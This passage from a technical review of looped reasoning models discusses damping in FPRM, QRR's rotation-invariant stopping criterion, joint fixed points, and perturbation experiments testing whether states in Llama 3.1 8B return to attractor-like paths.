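Damping would thus remove a flip like FPRM's but make a spiral like HRM's last about twice as long.

FPRM adjusts η as it runs. It tracks the smallest gap so far between z and f(z), relative to the size of f(z). When that smallest gap has not shrunk for a set number of steps, FPRM multiplies η by a constant slightly below 1. The gap is a better measure of settling than the distance the state moves, because that distance is η times the gap and can shrink just because η does. FPRM can also stop because η has reached its minimum, in which case the state may not have settled.

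Movahedi and colleagues compared Sudoku accuracy with and without damping, using three training runs per setting.

| Damping in training | Damping in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90.3% ± 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 87.2% ± 3.9 |
| No | Yes | 83.8% ± 2.7 |
| No | No | 87.2% ± 2.2 |

On average, applying damping after training helped the models that had trained with it and harmed the others. These results are tentative because the differences are similar in size to the variation between runs. The drop in the third row would fit Park and Rusch's finding that suppressing oscillation can harm performance, but damping shrinks every part of the update, so we can't tell whether suppressing the oscillation caused the drop.

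### Motion that does not change the output

Some motion can continue forever without affecting the answer. Park and Rusch designed a looped model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), with such motion built in. It groups each token's coordinates into pairs and treats every pair as a complex number. Rotating all of a token's pairs by the same angle leaves the prediction unchanged, and each token can have its own angle. The model's step T also satisfies

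T(g·z) = g·T(z)

for every such set of rotations g. Rotating the state before a step therefore has the same effect as rotating it afterwards, and the rotation can never influence anything else.

If a state turns by 45 degrees per step and otherwise stays the same, it moves by 0.77 times its own length each time and looks far from settled. QRR instead measures

min over g of ‖T(z) − g·z‖ / ‖z‖,

which is zero in this case. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the median run stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 99.9% of the answers were correct when it stopped, compared with 91.1%. About 2% of QRR's runs did not stop within the limit. A variant with one shared angle for all tokens solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never met the stopping criterion, which suggests that the tokens kept rotating by different amounts after the answer had settled.

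These results do not show that FPRM's or HRM's oscillations are equally irrelevant. QRR's rotations come from its design, and Park and Rusch do not claim that these rotations correspond to the slow modes in the other models. QRR also has other oscillating modes that can affect its answer, and it differs from FPRM in further ways, such as carrying momentum from one step to the next.

In a model without such a symmetry, an unchanged output is weaker evidence. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) defines a joint fixed point as a state that changes in the next step while the output computed from it stays the same. For example, a final normalisation gives the same output for a state and for twice that state.

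A joint fixed point guarantees only that the output stays the same for one step. Suppose each step shifts three coordinates one place to the left, moving the first to the end, and the output is the first coordinate. The state (1, 1, 5) becomes (1, 5, 1) and then (5, 1, 1), so the output is 1, 1 and then 5. The motion affects the output, but the effect doesn't appear until the second step. To show that a component is irrelevant, one should therefore change its amplitude and check the outputs of many later passes.

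### Moving states in an ordinary transformer

*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) recommends the test for an attracting cycle introduced earlier: push the state off its path and measure its return. The return should be measured by the state's distance to the nearest point on the cycle, because the state can rejoin the same orbit ahead of or behind the undisturbed run. Comparing the two runs step by step would then wrongly suggest that it never came back.

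Fernando and Guitchounts tried a similar intervention on Llama 3.1 8B in the 2025 paper that reported the rotation counts. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two principal components. For one prompt, they replaced the state at the input to a chosen layer's attention with the state for each grid point in turn, then followed its path over the next 12 sublayers.

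States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned closer to the usual path than states moved at layers 0 or 31. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret this as self-correction and compare it to an attractor. They describe the effect as strongest in the lower layers, although moving the state at layer 0 gave highly variable paths. Layer 31 is the last, so a state moved there has almost no opportunity to return.

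The intervention changed much more than the state's position in the plane. A state rebuilt from two components has the average value in every other direction, so it loses most of what distinguished the original prompt. Even a state rebuilt at the original's position in the plane would differ from the original. Testing that state would be a good control, because it would separate the effect of the lost information from the effect of the move. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that their large jumps may not reflect how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs.

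Even a clear return would be weak evidence for an attractor, because every layer has different weights. Suppose three successive layers multiply a displacement by 0.2, 0.2 and 50. After two layers, only 4% of it is left, which looks like strong self-correction, but after the third it is twice its original size.

A state can also return for reasons other than stability. A single layer might overwrite the directions in which the state was moved, much as a late sublayer cancels the extreme values on the first token. If the experiment changed only the last token, attention could restore some of the lost information by copying it from earlier tokens.

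Smaller displacements would give a more informative test. One could slightly change the amplitude of a suspected oscillation in the recorded state, leave every other direction unchanged, and track the resulting displacement in the full activation space through to the final logits. As a control, one could apply displacements of the same length along other directions in which the states naturally vary. If the oscillation's displacement consistently shrank faster than the controls, the layers would be correcting it selectively. If it changed the logits more, the model would depend on that component more than on the others.
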